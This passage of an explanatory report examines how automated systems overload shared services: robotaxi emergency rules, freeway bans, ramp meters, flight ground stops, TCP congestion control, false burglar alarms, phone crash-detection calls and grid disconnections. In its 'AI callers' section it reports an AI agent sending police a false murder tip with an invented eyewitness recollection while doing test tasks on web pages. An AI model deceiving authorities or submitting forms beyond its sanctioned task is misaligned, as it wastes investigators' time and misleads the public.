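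The sender can use any common means of communication and can identify the place by its address, an intersection, coordinates or any other customary description. The message must include an initial duration based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency, and an official can extend that duration. An official who wants to start using the system notifies the company, which then has 30 business days to provide the information needed to send and receive messages. A city that waits until an earthquake to notify the company may therefore be unable to use the system during the emergency.

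The company has two minutes from receiving a message to issue direction to its fleet, but the statute sets no deadline for the cars to be gone. According to a California Legislature analysis, companies must "direct their vehicles to leave the identified areas within two minutes", which could mean that either the instruction or the departure must happen in that time. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has adopted the narrower reading. According to the *Final Statement of Reasons* for its 2026 regulations, the DMV rewrote its definition of an "avoidance area" to refer to the company's duty to issue direction, after commenters complained that the draft went beyond the statute.

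Firefighters reached the substation on 20 December two minutes after their dispatch, so a company that took its full two minutes would have sent its order just as they arrived. On Grant Avenue the first unit took four minutes, which would have left the cars two minutes to get away. At 15 km/h, a car covers 500 metres in that time if nothing is in front of it, but a car waiting for a remote worker may not move at all.

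The size of the area also matters. The car that blocked Grant Avenue was at Sacramento Street, while the fire was near Saint Louis Alley, so a tight boundary around the fire might have missed the car. A wider boundary would protect more of the fire engines' route but would also send more cars through the streets the engines were using.

For cars that stay put, the statute has other provisions:

- **Telephone line.** The company must keep a free line for emergency officials and answer within 30 seconds. The person who answers must be aware of what all the company's cars on public roads are doing.
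- **Voice link.** Every car needs a two-way device through which an official standing nearby can reach a remote worker within 30 seconds.
- **Remote control.** The remote worker must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the official directs, or let the official move it.
- **Manual override.** If the car has controls that let someone on the spot move it, the company must give police and firefighters access to them in an emergency and train them to use them.

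Heavy trucks are exempt from the voice link and override rules but not from the telephone line or the geofence. With a 30-second limit on answering, callers would have waited no more than about 16 minutes in total across the 31 calls of 20 December.

The statute bars the DMV from renewing, reinstating or expanding a permit unless the company certifies that it complies with these communication and override rules. The certification does not cover geofencing, which is in a different subdivision. An emergency must also be sudden and unexpected. The power cut would surely qualify, but a large crowd at an advertised fireworks show probably would not unless something else went wrong.

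Section 38751 does not require anyone to publish how often officials send geofencing messages or how quickly the cars leave, so outsiders have little to judge the law by. Another law, SB 1246, should improve this. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) says Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026 and its requirements apply from July 2028. Companies will have to acknowledge each geofencing message within two minutes and keep records of their responses to emergencies and officials' requests. The DMV will publish a summary every quarter.

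The new law also requires companies to send a technician immediately when a car obstructs traffic or emergency access. Conklin (2026), writing for the state's association of cities in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, notes that companies currently have no duty to help at the scene. If many cars fail at once, the company will have to tell local governments the cars' locations and condition.

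Cities and counties will be able to sue for up to $10,000 per vehicle when a car blocks an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes. The car that held up the ambulance in December might well have met that test. The threshold excludes shorter delays that can still do serious harm, such as holding up a fire engine for ten minutes while a fire spreads.

SB 1246 also calls for enough communications capacity to support the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions. The bottleneck in December was the time staff took to answer, so if this requirement doesn't cover staffing, a company could meet it by buying more bandwidth without hiring anyone and have the same queue again.

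Texas has taken a different approach after robotaxis there blocked first responders. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that the state will require companies to have a licence and an emergency response plan. San Francisco wants California to require plans too, and has asked that they grow with the size of the fleet and be tested in joint exercises. In addition to these plans, dispatchers need an order they can send during a fire.

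U.S. Representative Kevin Mullin has introduced a bill that would require a 24-hour hotline and give the national regulator two years to set minimum standards. According to the Legal 500 article, this Congress is unlikely to act on it.

### Restricting a company's permit

Geofencing is of little use against a fault that could appear at any roadworks in the state. California can instead restrict a company's permit, as it did in November 2026 when it banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

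Months earlier, in May, Waymo had voluntarily paused freeway rides after several of its cars drove into freeway construction zones. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles because their software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, the cars returned to the freeways in July.

On 5 November, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic behind them on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the DMV restricted both of Waymo's driverless permits, one for commercial service and one for testing, as MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports.

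The department's stated reason was that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. Waymo replied that the recent encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. This is a weak defense, since a car that enters an active work zone endangers workers even if it hits no one.

The fact that the incidents were repeated is more persuasive. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports the DMV's view that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had made corrections. A first incursion could have been a fluke, but another after a recall suggests that the repair did not work. However, waiting for such evidence left road workers exposed to the risk.

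The order came five days after the Highway Patrol incident, whereas the department took 22 days to suspend Cruise's driverless permits in 2023. It was also narrower, because Waymo could still carry passengers on ordinary streets. This keeps most of the service running but moves longer trips onto city streets, where the cars are more likely to get in the way of a fire engine.

Waymo went further than California required. On the day of the ban, the company also stopped offering freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). California's DMV has no authority in those cities, but a fault in recognising roadworks would probably affect Waymo's cars there too.

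The ban will last until Waymo shows that its fixes work. The company must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, and the department will then decide whether they may return. The department has not said publicly how many closures the cars would have to pass safely. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel who can take over if a car heads for a work crew.

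## Limiting traffic instead of stopping it

California's ban removed all of Waymo's driverless cars from the freeways. Halving their number would have been a poor substitute, because any car that still entered a work zone would have been just as dangerous to the people there. Limiting the number of vehicles suits problems caused by having too many at once, when each vehicle is harmless by itself.

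For such problems, a throttle usually causes less disruption than a halt. Suppose 2,000 cars an hour arrive at a bridge that can carry 1,800. Closing the bridge for half an hour would delay 1,000 cars, 900 of which could have crossed in that time. Holding back 200 cars an hour would delay only the excess and keep the bridge in full use.

A throttle mostly moves a queue, because the excess cars still have to wait somewhere. The throttle is useful if the queue does less harm in its new place. Throttling also requires some remaining capacity to share out, and working sensors and communications to do so.

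### Traffic lights on motorway ramps

A ramp meter is a traffic light on a motorway entrance that lets cars in a few at a time. When too many cars merge at once, traffic slows and the motorway carries fewer cars than it can when traffic flows freely. Holding some cars back can therefore increase the number that get through.

Papageorgiou, Hadj-Salem and Blosseville, in *ALINEA*, give a simple rule for setting the rate:

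$$r_k = r_{k-1} + K(\hat{o} - o_k)$$

Here *r* is the number of cars an hour that the light lets in, and *o* is the occupancy, the percentage of time that a vehicle is over a detector just past the ramp. The target occupancy is ô, and K sets how strongly the light responds. If K is 70 cars an hour per percentage point and the target is 20%, a reading of 25% lowers the rate from 900 to 550 cars an hour. A reading of 22%, perhaps a minute later, lowers it to 410, and a reading of 18% after that raises it back to 550.

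The rule uses occupancy rather than a count of passing cars because the count can be the same on a half-empty road as in a jam. It also adjusts the rate when occupancy departs even slightly from the target. Some older systems waited until occupancy crossed a threshold and then cut the rate to its minimum, which could leave motorway capacity unused.

Because the rule keeps correcting the rate, it can cope with undiagnosed faults. At one ramp in Paris, the number of cars entering differed from the number ordered by an average of 180 an hour, and the feedback compensated. But if K is far too high, the rate swings up and down without settling. A detector far downstream can also miss a jam that forms between it and the ramp.

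Papageorgiou and colleagues, who designed the rule, report that an early version clearly outperformed other methods during six months of trials in Paris. They also cite Dutch field results in its favour.

A motorway on-ramp can hold only a limited queue. In Paris, an override let more cars onto the motorway to keep the queue from interfering with traffic on the streets behind it. This sends some of the congestion back to the motorway, so ramp metering protects the motorway least when the ramps are full.

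### Switching off the meters in Minnesota

By 2000 Minnesota's transport department had installed about 430 ramp meters in the Twin Cities of Minneapolis and Saint Paul. Streets.mn's *Metering Motoring* (2014) reports that waits at some ramps had reached 20 minutes or more. After a state senator campaigned against the meters, the legislature ordered the department to switch them off for a test, which the department's engineers expected to be a catastrophe.

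Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001) compared five weeks with ramp meters on and five with them off. The shutdown lasted from 16 October to 8 December 2000. Without meters, freeway traffic volume fell by 9%, and peak throughput, measured in vehicle miles, fell by 14%. Traffic on parallel main roads did not change significantly, so the missing cars probably travelled at other times or on unmonitored streets.

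Drivers no longer waited at the ramps, where the average wait in the peak period had been 2.3 minutes. But a typical nine-mile stretch of freeway, which had taken about 12 minutes, now took 2.5 minutes longer. Drivers who had used a metered ramp and travelled nine miles lost slightly more time than they saved, and those who had never waited at a meter lost time without saving any.

Crashes in the peak periods rose from 261 to 476. Some of that increase came from shorter days and worse weather. Cambridge Systematics estimated from earlier years that the second period would have had 377 crashes without the shutdown, so the shutdown increased crashes by about 26%. That figure depends on the seasonal adjustment, but it is consistent with studies in other cities, which found that meters reduced crashes by 5% to 50%.

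The evaluation put the annual benefit of metering at $40 million, about 15 times what the meters cost. More predictable journeys accounted for $25 million and fewer crashes for $18 million. Faster average journeys saved about 25,000 hours a year across the region, worth $247,000. The estimate also counted $8 million of extra fuel as a cost, although the method ignored the fuel that cars waste by braking and accelerating in unmetered traffic.

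Ramp meters disproportionately benefited people making long journeys. A driver who joins the freeway outside the metered area gets a clear road into the city without waiting at a ramp, while one who lives near the centre and travels two exits may wait five minutes at the ramp to save one minute of driving. Levinson and Zhang (2004) found in *Evaluating Effectiveness of Ramp Meters* that on one freeway, Highway 169, the meters helped trips of more than three exits and hurt shorter ones. They also found that metering may not shorten journeys at all once the wait at the ramp is included.

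This unfairness is hard to remove without losing some of the benefit. In *Measuring the Equity and Efficiency of Ramp Meters* (Levinson, Zhang and Sheikh, 2004), the most efficient way of controlling the ramps was also the least equitable. Meters work partly by discouraging short trips, which can be reasonable if the trips can wait. In *Estimation of Demand Response to Ramp Metering*, Zhang and Levinson found that drivers put off short trips unrelated to work until the meters were off. A short commute is harder to put off, and the engineer in charge of the meters told a newspaper that he would encourage some drivers with long waits to "change jobs or change houses".

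The department switched the meters back on in December 2000 at their fastest rate and later limited waits to four minutes. Freeway speeds were 5 to 10% lower in 2001 than in 2000, but support for a complete shutdown fell from 21% to about 14%, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2002). Drivers seem to have accepted a somewhat slower freeway in return for a limit on waits.

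### Holding flights on the ground

When fog or high winds reduce the number of planes an airport can land, US air traffic managers hold flights at their departure airports, because aircraft waiting in the air burn fuel and take up airspace.

They usually do this with a ground delay programme, which matches arrivals to what the airport can accept. Aero Corner's *What Is a Ground Stop?* gives the example of 47 flights due at Newark in an hour when the airport can accept only 32. Software assigns each flight a landing slot and works backwards to a departure time, and the pilot must depart within five minutes of that time. If the 47 flights were evenly spaced, the last would land about 28 minutes late and the average delay would be about 14 minutes, provided the next hour had room for the 15 left over.

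A ground stop holds every flight that meets some criterion, such as all departures to San Francisco. Pilots get no departure time, only the time when managers will review the stop and either extend or cancel it. The FAA's *Section 13. Ground Stop(s)*, part of the US aviation regulator's orders to its staff, requires them to consider milder measures first. A held flight may leave only with the approval of whoever ordered the stop. A local facility may order a stop if it expects the trouble to last no more than 30 minutes, but it needs permission from the national command centre to extend it.

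A closed airport has no landing slots to share out, so the obvious choice is a ground stop rather than a delay programme. Managers also use ground stops to gain time while they set up a delay programme, as FOX Weather's *Airport ground stops vs. ground delays* explains.

A delay programme depends on a forecast made hours ahead. If the fog at San Francisco lifts early, a plane still on the ground in Boston can't get there in time to use the empty runway, and its passengers have waited unnecessarily. If the fog lasts longer than expected, planes already on their way may have to circle after all.

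Limiting traffic makes sense when a shared system is short of staff but still working, as air traffic control was during the federal government shutdown in November 2025. The FAA ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 major airports and planned to raise the cut from 6% to 8% and then 10%. It stopped at 6% after the number of staffing alerts fell from 81 on 8 November to 4 on 12 November, according to ConsumerAffairs' *The FAA is limiting flight cancellations to 6% per day*.

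On 13 November 2026, communications failed at the regional centres that guide high-altitude traffic, and the FAA stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. WKNO's *FAA lifts the nationwide ground stop for all U.S. airports* (2026) reported that airlines had delayed more than 10,000 flights and cancelled 5,000 by 8 p.m. Eastern time. The transportation secretary said that overloaded routers had been sending inconsistent information, according to Chicago Crusader's *Flights resume after four-hour nationwide shutdown* (2026). Without data they can trust, managers can't safely calculate how many flights to allow, so the halt was probably justified despite the disruption.

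### Appointments for trucks and ships

Ports can limit trucks in a similar way. With a truck appointment system, a terminal decides how many trucks it can serve each hour and offers that many slots. Drivers book a slot before they set out, so excess trucks wait at their depots instead of at the gate.

From 2003, a California law fined port terminals that kept trucks idling outside for more than 30 minutes, but terminals could avoid the fines by offering appointments. *Reducing Port-Related Truck Emissions* (Giuliano and O'Brien, 2007) found that the law had not reduced queues at the gates in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Most terminals saw little practical value in appointments, and a booking gave a driver little advantage if the terminal did not serve booked trucks first. Sydney's Port Botany has used stronger incentives since 2011. Trucking companies pay a penalty for missing a slot, and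 terminals pay one for serving trucks too slowly.

A much larger queue of ships formed off Los Angeles and Long Beach in 2021, when imports surged during the pandemic. Ships had previously joined the line when they arrived off the coast, so captains had reason to hurry across the Pacific and then wait at anchor. By November, dozens of container ships were anchored or drifting near the ports, and winter storms were approaching.

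On 16 November 2021, shipping industry groups introduced a system that based a ship's place in the queue on when it had left its previous port and how long the voyage should take, so a ship could sail slowly without losing its place. The groups also asked ships to wait about 150 miles offshore if they were crossing the Pacific, or at least 50 miles if they were coming along the coast.

The queue moved farther offshore but did not shrink. The Marine Exchange of Southern California, which monitors ship traffic there, counted 86 waiting container ships on the day the system began and a record 109 in January 2022, many of them far out at sea. Counting only the ships near the coast would have made the backlog appear to be falling. The backlog disappeared in late 2022, after imports dropped and importers sent more cargo through other ports.

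Moving the queue was still worthwhile. Ships that are spread out over the ocean are less likely to collide or drag their anchors in a storm, and their exhaust is farther from people's homes. Slower crossings also save fuel. But the berths could unload no more ships than before, so importers whose goods were at the back of the line didn't get them any sooner.

### How the internet slows itself down

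Each sender on the internet has to work out for itself when to slow down, because no dispatcher assigns slots. Before the late 1980s, senders did this badly.

*Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) describes a series of "congestion collapses", the first in October 1986. In that collapse, the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. When a network became congested, packets of data took longer to arrive. Computers resent the late packets as if they had been lost, which filled the network with copies, delayed everything further and left very little capacity for new data.

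Jacobson's remedies became part of TCP, the protocol that most internet traffic then used. A sender increases its rate steadily while its packets get through, typically by one packet per round trip. When it detects a loss, it cuts the rate sharply, by half in the original version. The cut lets the queue in the network drain, and the sender then raises its rate slowly to test whether there is room for more.

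This also tends to divide the capacity evenly. Suppose two senders share a link that can carry 100 packets per round trip, and one sends 70 while the other sends 30. After a loss, they drop to 35 and 15. If each then adds 25, they reach 60 and 40. After the next loss and recovery, they reach 55 and 45. The gap halves each time, although neither sender has any information about the other. The example assumes that both detect every loss and have the same round-trip time. In practice, senders with shorter round trips speed up faster and usually get more capacity.

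TCP relies on voluntary compliance because each sender's computer controls its own sending rate. A program that ignores packet losses keeps its rate while others cut theirs. A user can also open ten connections and get roughly ten shares of the bandwidth. The system has probably lasted because operating systems include congestion control, so most people comply by default.

Even a well-intentioned change can make senders share a link less equally. In 2016, Google introduced a method called BBR, which estimates the capacity of a path instead of slowing down after every loss. *Modeling BBR's Interactions with Loss-Based Congestion Control* (Ware et al., 2019) found that one BBR connection could take about 40% of a link while competing with as many as 16 conventional ones, when an equal share would have been about 6%. Google has since revised BBR. Network operators can also enforce limits, for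 example by giving each sender a separate queue. The circuit breaker that Fairhurst specified can cut off traffic that does not slow down.

### When a cap works better than a charge

Ramp meters and landing slots limit traffic directly. A port or airport could instead charge for access, as in Naor's toll on a queue, and let users decide whether the trip is worth the price.

Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out which is better when the authority doesn't know exactly how much users value access. If demand is higher than expected, a cap turns away some users who would have gained a great deal, whereas a charge lets too much traffic in. The better choice depends on which of these mistakes costs more. Adapted to congestion, his result for the expected advantage of a charge over a cap is

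$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2 (v - d)}{2v^2}$$

Here σ² is the variance of the authority's error about the value of access. Each truck admitted lowers the value of admitting the next one by *v* and raises the harm from the next one by *d*. If harm rises faster than value falls, Δ is negative and the cap is better.

If a truck's time is worth $60 an hour, the queue formula for the port gate that handles 100 trucks an hour gives a *d* of about 10 cents at 50 arrivals an hour and $96 at 95. If *v* is $1, the charge is better up to about 77 arrivals an hour, and the cap is better above that.

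Suppose the port sets a charge that it expects to bring 50 trucks an hour, but 58 come. The average time at the gate rises from 1.2 minutes to 1.4, which hardly matters. If it expects 90 and 98 come, the average rises from 6 minutes to 30. A cap of 90 trucks an hour would prevent that increase, but the port would have to turn away eight trucks an hour.

Weitzman's formula treats *v* and *d* as constant, but they are roughly constant only over a narrow range of traffic. The example also ignores drivers who stay away because they expect a long queue, which makes a charge somewhat safer than it appears here. The exact crossover is therefore unreliable, but the case for a cap still becomes much stronger near capacity.

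The terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach have tried both daytime fees and appointments. In 2005 they began charging a fee on most containers that trucks moved during the day, which shifted a large share of the traffic to the evening. But trucks gathered outside before 6 p.m. to wait for the fee to end. In 2018 the terminals replaced it with a flat fee at all hours and relied on appointments to spread out the trucks.

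When traffic is capped, someone must decide who gets the limited places. For the summer of 2026, airlines planned more than 3,080 flights on peak days at Chicago O'Hare, and the FAA limited the airport to 2,708 a day. According to DLA Piper (2026), the agency divided these flights among the airlines in proportion to their approved schedules for the previous summer. It also set limits for each half-hour. Without them, airlines could have kept to the daily total and still overloaded the runways at busy times.

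Dividing places by past schedules is quick, but it favours established airlines over newcomers. It may also give a place to a half-empty flight while a full one has to go elsewhere. If airlines could buy and sell their places, the total would stay fixed and more of them would go to the flights airlines valued most.

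## Automated calls and alarms that use up emergency services

A 911 dispatcher can't turn away calls in a busy hour the way an airport can delay or divert flights, because nobody knows whether a caller is in danger until someone answers. Each shift has a fixed number of call-takers and crews, and a false call takes up their time just as a real one does.

Many call centres are already short of staff. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Bots Are Helping 911 Dispatchers with Their Workload* reports that one in four jobs at US 911 centres was vacant between 2019 and 2022. In Cook County, Minnesota, one dispatcher works at a time and is also responsible for the jail's inmates, according to FOX 29's *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*.

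Suppose a lone dispatcher receives two real calls an hour, and each takes ten minutes on average. The formula for the port gate gives an average wait of five minutes before the dispatcher answers. Adding two false calls an hour of the same average length would raise the wait to 20 minutes. A dispatcher can put one caller on hold to answer another, so actual waits should be shorter, but the false calls still take up a third of the dispatcher's time.

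### Burglar alarms

When a burglar alarm goes off, the alarm company usually phones the building. If nobody answers, or the person who answers doesn't know the code, the company calls the police. *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response* (Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan, 2020) puts the share of US police responses to these calls that are false alarms at 94 to 99%. The usual causes are owners' mistakes and faulty equipment. The paper also cites a British study in which insects set off 30% of alarms and pets another 10%.

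Each response to an alarm takes about 11 minutes of a dispatcher's time and usually 20 minutes for each of two officers. If 99% of alarms are false, police spend 66 officer-hours on false alarms for every real one, compared with about 10 if 94% are false.

Cities have tried three main remedies. The first is a fine. Los Angeles began penalising addresses that had two false alarms in a year, and alarm calls fell by 21%. But the Los Angeles Times' *New Burglar Alarm Policy Cuts Calls, Officials Say, but False Alarms Persist* reports that 96% of the alarms officers went to were still false. That percentage understates the effect of the fines, because real burglaries are so rare. If 99 alarms in 100 are false and a city prevents half of the false ones, 98% of the rest are still false. The drop in calls is a better measure, though Los Angeles officers still answered 14,304 false alarms in two months.

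Police can also stop responding to alarms from addresses with repeated false alarms, which amounts to a kill switch for one address. Cobb County in Georgia put more than 3,000 homes on a no-response list. This saves police time, but it also means that they may not respond to an alarm set off by a real burglary.

Under **verified response**, police come only after someone has confirmed a break-in or an attempt, in person or by camera. The alarm owner can check the building or pay a private guard to do it. The guard serves as a second detector whose errors are mostly unrelated to the sensor's. For example, a spider on a motion detector can set off the alarm, but a guard at the building wouldn't mistake it for a break-in.

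Salt Lake City adopted verified response on 1 December 2000. The figures below come from the Salt Lake City Police Department's *Verified Response*.

| Year | Alarms police responded to | Real alarms among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 10,542 | 97 |
| 1999 | 8,236 | 23 |
| 2000 | 9,439 | 64 |
| 2001 | 898 | 5 |
| 2002 | 803 | 10 |

The department says the change freed 8,482 officer-hours in the first year and shortened its response to high-priority emergencies by nearly a minute. Officers still respond immediately to alarms that a person sets off, such as a shop's robbery button, even though 99% of these are false too. This exception can be sensible, since reaching one armed robbery in time could well be worth 99 wasted trips.

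Real alarms fell almost as steeply as false ones, and the department does not explain why. Guards who found a break-in may have reported it as a crime in progress, so it no longer counted as an alarm. Some burglars may also have left before anyone called the police.

Other cities had mixed results. Blackstone and colleagues give figures for eight that adopted the policy. Over two years, false alarms fell by 97% in Milwaukee and 92% in Salt Lake City, but by only 7 to 24% in the four Colorado cities.

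### Does verification delay help?

Verification probably speeds up help for an owner who pays for a guard, although the alarm industry objects that a burglar gains time while somebody checks the building. In Salt Lake City, police had been taking 40 minutes on average to reach an alarm because they gave alarms low priority. Blackstone and colleagues report that private guards typically arrive in 6 to 15 minutes. They also cite figures from Southern California, where police took about two and a half hours to respond to an alarm. A guard there arrived within 15 minutes on average, and police came within 10 minutes of a guard reporting a burglary. An owner who can't afford a guard may have to check the building in person and may meet the burglar.

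The effect on crime is harder to establish. *Verified Response Law Isn't Working*, an industry column in SecurityInfoWatch, points out that Salt Lake City had 15,530 property crimes in 2000 and 15,859 in 2005, while property crime fell in the rest of the country. That is a 2% rise, and the count includes thefts that a burglar alarm could not prevent.

Blackstone and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They compared Salt Lake City with a combination of similar cities that had not adopted the policy, and estimated that it reduced burglaries by 26%. Burglaries in the city stayed roughly level from 2000 to 2006, at about 2,200 to 2,500 a year. Their estimate implies that the city would have had about a third more burglaries without the policy, which is hard to believe if property crime was falling nationally. Still, the evidence makes a surge in burglaries, which was the main fear, unlikely.

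### Phones that call for help by mistake

Salt Lake City could change how its police responded to alarms, but call centres had much less control when smartphones began to dial emergency numbers by mistake.

In 2022 Apple introduced crash detection, which calls 911 if a phone or watch senses a jolt like that of a severe car crash and its owner does not respond. Skiers' falls also set it off. The dispatch centre in Summit County, Colorado, received 111 automatic crash notifications in November 2022, 338 in December and 524 in January, according to The Denver Gazette's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams*. iMore's *iPhone 14 has another crash detection problem, this time it's skiing* reports that nearby Pitkin County received 15 to 20 a day, none of them for a real emergency on the slopes. In Cook County, 155 false calls after 1 December took dispatchers, who work alone, nearly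 30 hours to handle, or about 12 minutes each.

The counties could not turn the feature off. The Colorado Sun reported that Summit County's sheriff contacted Apple through its online portal for law enforcement, and that the company told him in the autumn that an update would reduce the calls. *Apple responds to false crash detection report* (2023) quotes the company as saying that it had adjusted the feature in two software updates in 2022. Apple also sent four employees to watch Summit County's dispatchers for a day. The calls kept increasing in January, although there may have been more skiers by then, and many owners may not yet have installed the updates. Apple promised Pitkin County a further fix in the first quarter of 2023.

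Android phones caused a larger problem in Europe. An update that reached British users between October 2022 and February 2023 added a shortcut that calls 999 after five or more presses of the power button, which can easily happen in a pocket. Dorset Police's *Police ask 999 callers to stay on the line* reports that accidental calls rose by 112%. These calls took about 20 minutes each and used more than 1,000 hours of staff time in May 2023. Devon and Cornwall Police received 169 silent calls in 19 hours one Sunday, according to AppleInsider's *Android has an emergency call false positive problem too*. At 20 minutes each, those calls would have kept three people busy the whole time.

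The police could only ask people to stay on the line and explain the mistake, or to switch the shortcut off. In June, Google also advised users to switch it off until the companies had fixed it (Cuthbertson, 2023, *Android update blamed for record number of 999 calls*). By mid-July, phone updates had added a countdown that cancels the call unless the user confirms it (Daily Herald, 2023, *Problematic phone software causing surge in fake 911 calls in Kane County*). The fix came about two months after the problem began in that part of Illinois, but at least five months after the update had reached British phones. Cuthbertson describes an earlier countdown, already in place in June, that let the user cancel the call. That gives little protection if the phone is in a pocket, so requiring confirmation is probably the more important change.

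### AI callers

No well-documented case yet exists of an AI agent phoning an emergency number on its own initiative. In the nearest known case, on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 used a web form to send Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic had told it not to submit anything destructive but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

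The police system marked the false tip as spam, so it never reached a detective. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later and told the police nine days after that. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that US officials now require AI companies to notify those affected by such incidents. One false tip took almost no police time, but an agent that sent thousands could bury the genuine ones, and 72 days would be far too long to wait before stopping it.

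People already use AI voices for hoax calls that send armed police to a school or somebody's home. KBIA's *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers* (2026) reports that in a 2026 survey of 766 emergency communications workers, about 14% said hoaxers had targeted them with AI tools. The true share is uncertain because workers may miss a good imitation or suspect a real caller. Most hoaxers avoid dialling 911 because it reveals their location. They call a police station or courthouse instead, and staff there transfer the call to 911, so a filter on direct 911 calls would miss many hoaxes.

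### Using AI to filter calls

Some call centres now use AI to answer non-emergency lines. The San Diego County Sheriff's Office introduced such a system in March 2026, while people continued to answer every 911 call. Figueroa reports in *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI* that the system kept almost 20% of non-emergency calls away from dispatchers in its first week. On one Tuesday, non-emergency callers who still needed a dispatcher waited an average of 128 seconds, down from 211 on the same day a year earlier, though a single day is weak evidence. WTVR's *How AI is helping Virginia 911 call center improve response times* says that Arlington County in Virginia also reported nearly 16,000 fewer non-emergency calls in a quarter after it introduced AI.

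Automating a non-emergency line is risky because people with emergencies also ring it. In Craighead County, Arkansas, an AI system reduced dispatchers' non-emergency calls by 56%. Early on, it also told people reporting car crashes to file a report online, although the county sends an officer to every crash. Taylor reports in *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%* that words such as "emergency", "breathing" and "fire" now transfer a caller straight to a person. A caller who says that her father has collapsed uses none of those three words, so the system needs to recognise much more than a short list.

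Alarm companies' calls may be easier to automate because they follow a standard form. RapidSOS, which sells software to 911 centres, says they make up 20 to 30% of a centre's calls. Its AI answers them on a separate ten-digit line and collects the details, and a dispatcher decides whether to send anyone, according to Urgent Communications' *RapidSOS launches AI-powered Alarm Call Automation solution for 911 centers* (2024). This saves time for dispatchers but not for the officers who drive to false alarms.

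### Why blocking the calls is dangerous

A network breaker can cut off all the traffic that is causing congestion because somebody who loses a video call can try again later, but a breaker on an emergency line could cut off a person who can't call again. If Summit County had blocked every crash-detection call in January 2023, it would have avoided up to 524 calls, but it would also have blocked any call from a skier who had hit a tree and was lying unconscious out of sight. AppleInsider's *iPhone 14 crash detection still sending deluge of false alarms from skiers* reports that a dispatch supervisor in Utah gave that example when she asked skiers to leave the feature on.

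Suppose one automated call in 1,000 reports a real emergency and each false one takes 20 minutes to resolve. Blocking all automated calls would save 333 hours of staff time for every person it left without help. At $50 an hour, that time costs about $17,000, so it would be far better to pay for more staff. But a centre can't hire anyone during a surge, when answering false calls delays other callers who may be dying.

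A separate queue for automated calls lets dispatchers answer other calls first during a surge without dropping the automated ones. The queue needs its own staff or a maximum wait. Otherwise, its calls may wait as long as burglar alarms did in Salt Lake City before the city adopted verified response.

**Callbacks** let everyone keep access to emergency services, but they take a lot of time and many phone owners never answer. Dispatchers then can't tell a skier who didn't hear the phone from one who is unconscious. If one call in 500 is real, the injured person can't answer, and half of the other owners do, only about one in 250 of the unanswered calls is a real emergency. Summit County sent ski patrollers to check when nobody answered, Unofficial Networks reported. Grand County's dispatchers often screened the calls and didn't call back unless there was another sign of trouble.

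Changing the device is usually the better remedy, because the owner generally knows whether there is an emergency. A loud 20-second warning before a phone dials could save a dispatcher 20 minutes, though it would also delay help for someone who is unconscious. A skier in a helmet may not notice the warning, so the phone could also check whether its owner has started moving again.

The phone maker has less incentive than the call centre to fix the problem, because the maker gets credit for lives saved while the centre has to make the callbacks. Regulators could require makers to test automatic calling with emergency services before turning it on by default, and to release it gradually. If the Android shortcut had first reached one phone in 100, it would have caused at most about two of Devon and Cornwall's 169 silent calls that Sunday, and the makers could have corrected it before releasing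 it to everyone else.

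## When many machines stop at the same time

The Android shortcut flooded call centres because millions of phones had received the same update. Machines that have something in common can also stop together, as San Francisco's stalled Waymos did when they were all waiting for the same remote staff. In such a correlated stop, each machine may be following its safety rules exactly, and each would cause little trouble if it stopped alone.

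Power grids are especially vulnerable because supply has to match demand from second to second. The frequency of the current, normally 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America, rises when supply is too high and falls when it is too low. Large swings in frequency or voltage can damage equipment, so many devices disconnect themselves at a set limit. Each disconnection changes the conditions for the devices still connected.

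### Germany's 50.2 hertz problem

Until 2011, solar installations in Germany had to disconnect when the grid's frequency reached 50.2 Hz. This was harmless while solar panels supplied very little power. A frequency that high means there is too much supply, and removing a little of it helps.

As Germany installed more solar panels, the same setting threatened to cut off far more power than the grid's fast reserve could replace. According to *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from the German economics ministry (BMWi), solar plants with a capacity of around 9 gigawatts (GW) could have shut down abruptly on a sunny day. That is three times the 3 GW of fast reserve that the continental European grid keeps for sudden losses.

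A surplus of 1 GW could therefore have become a shortage of 8 GW almost at once. The frequency would then have plunged. Many small power plants were also set to disconnect if it fell to 49.5 Hz, which would have made the shortage worse.

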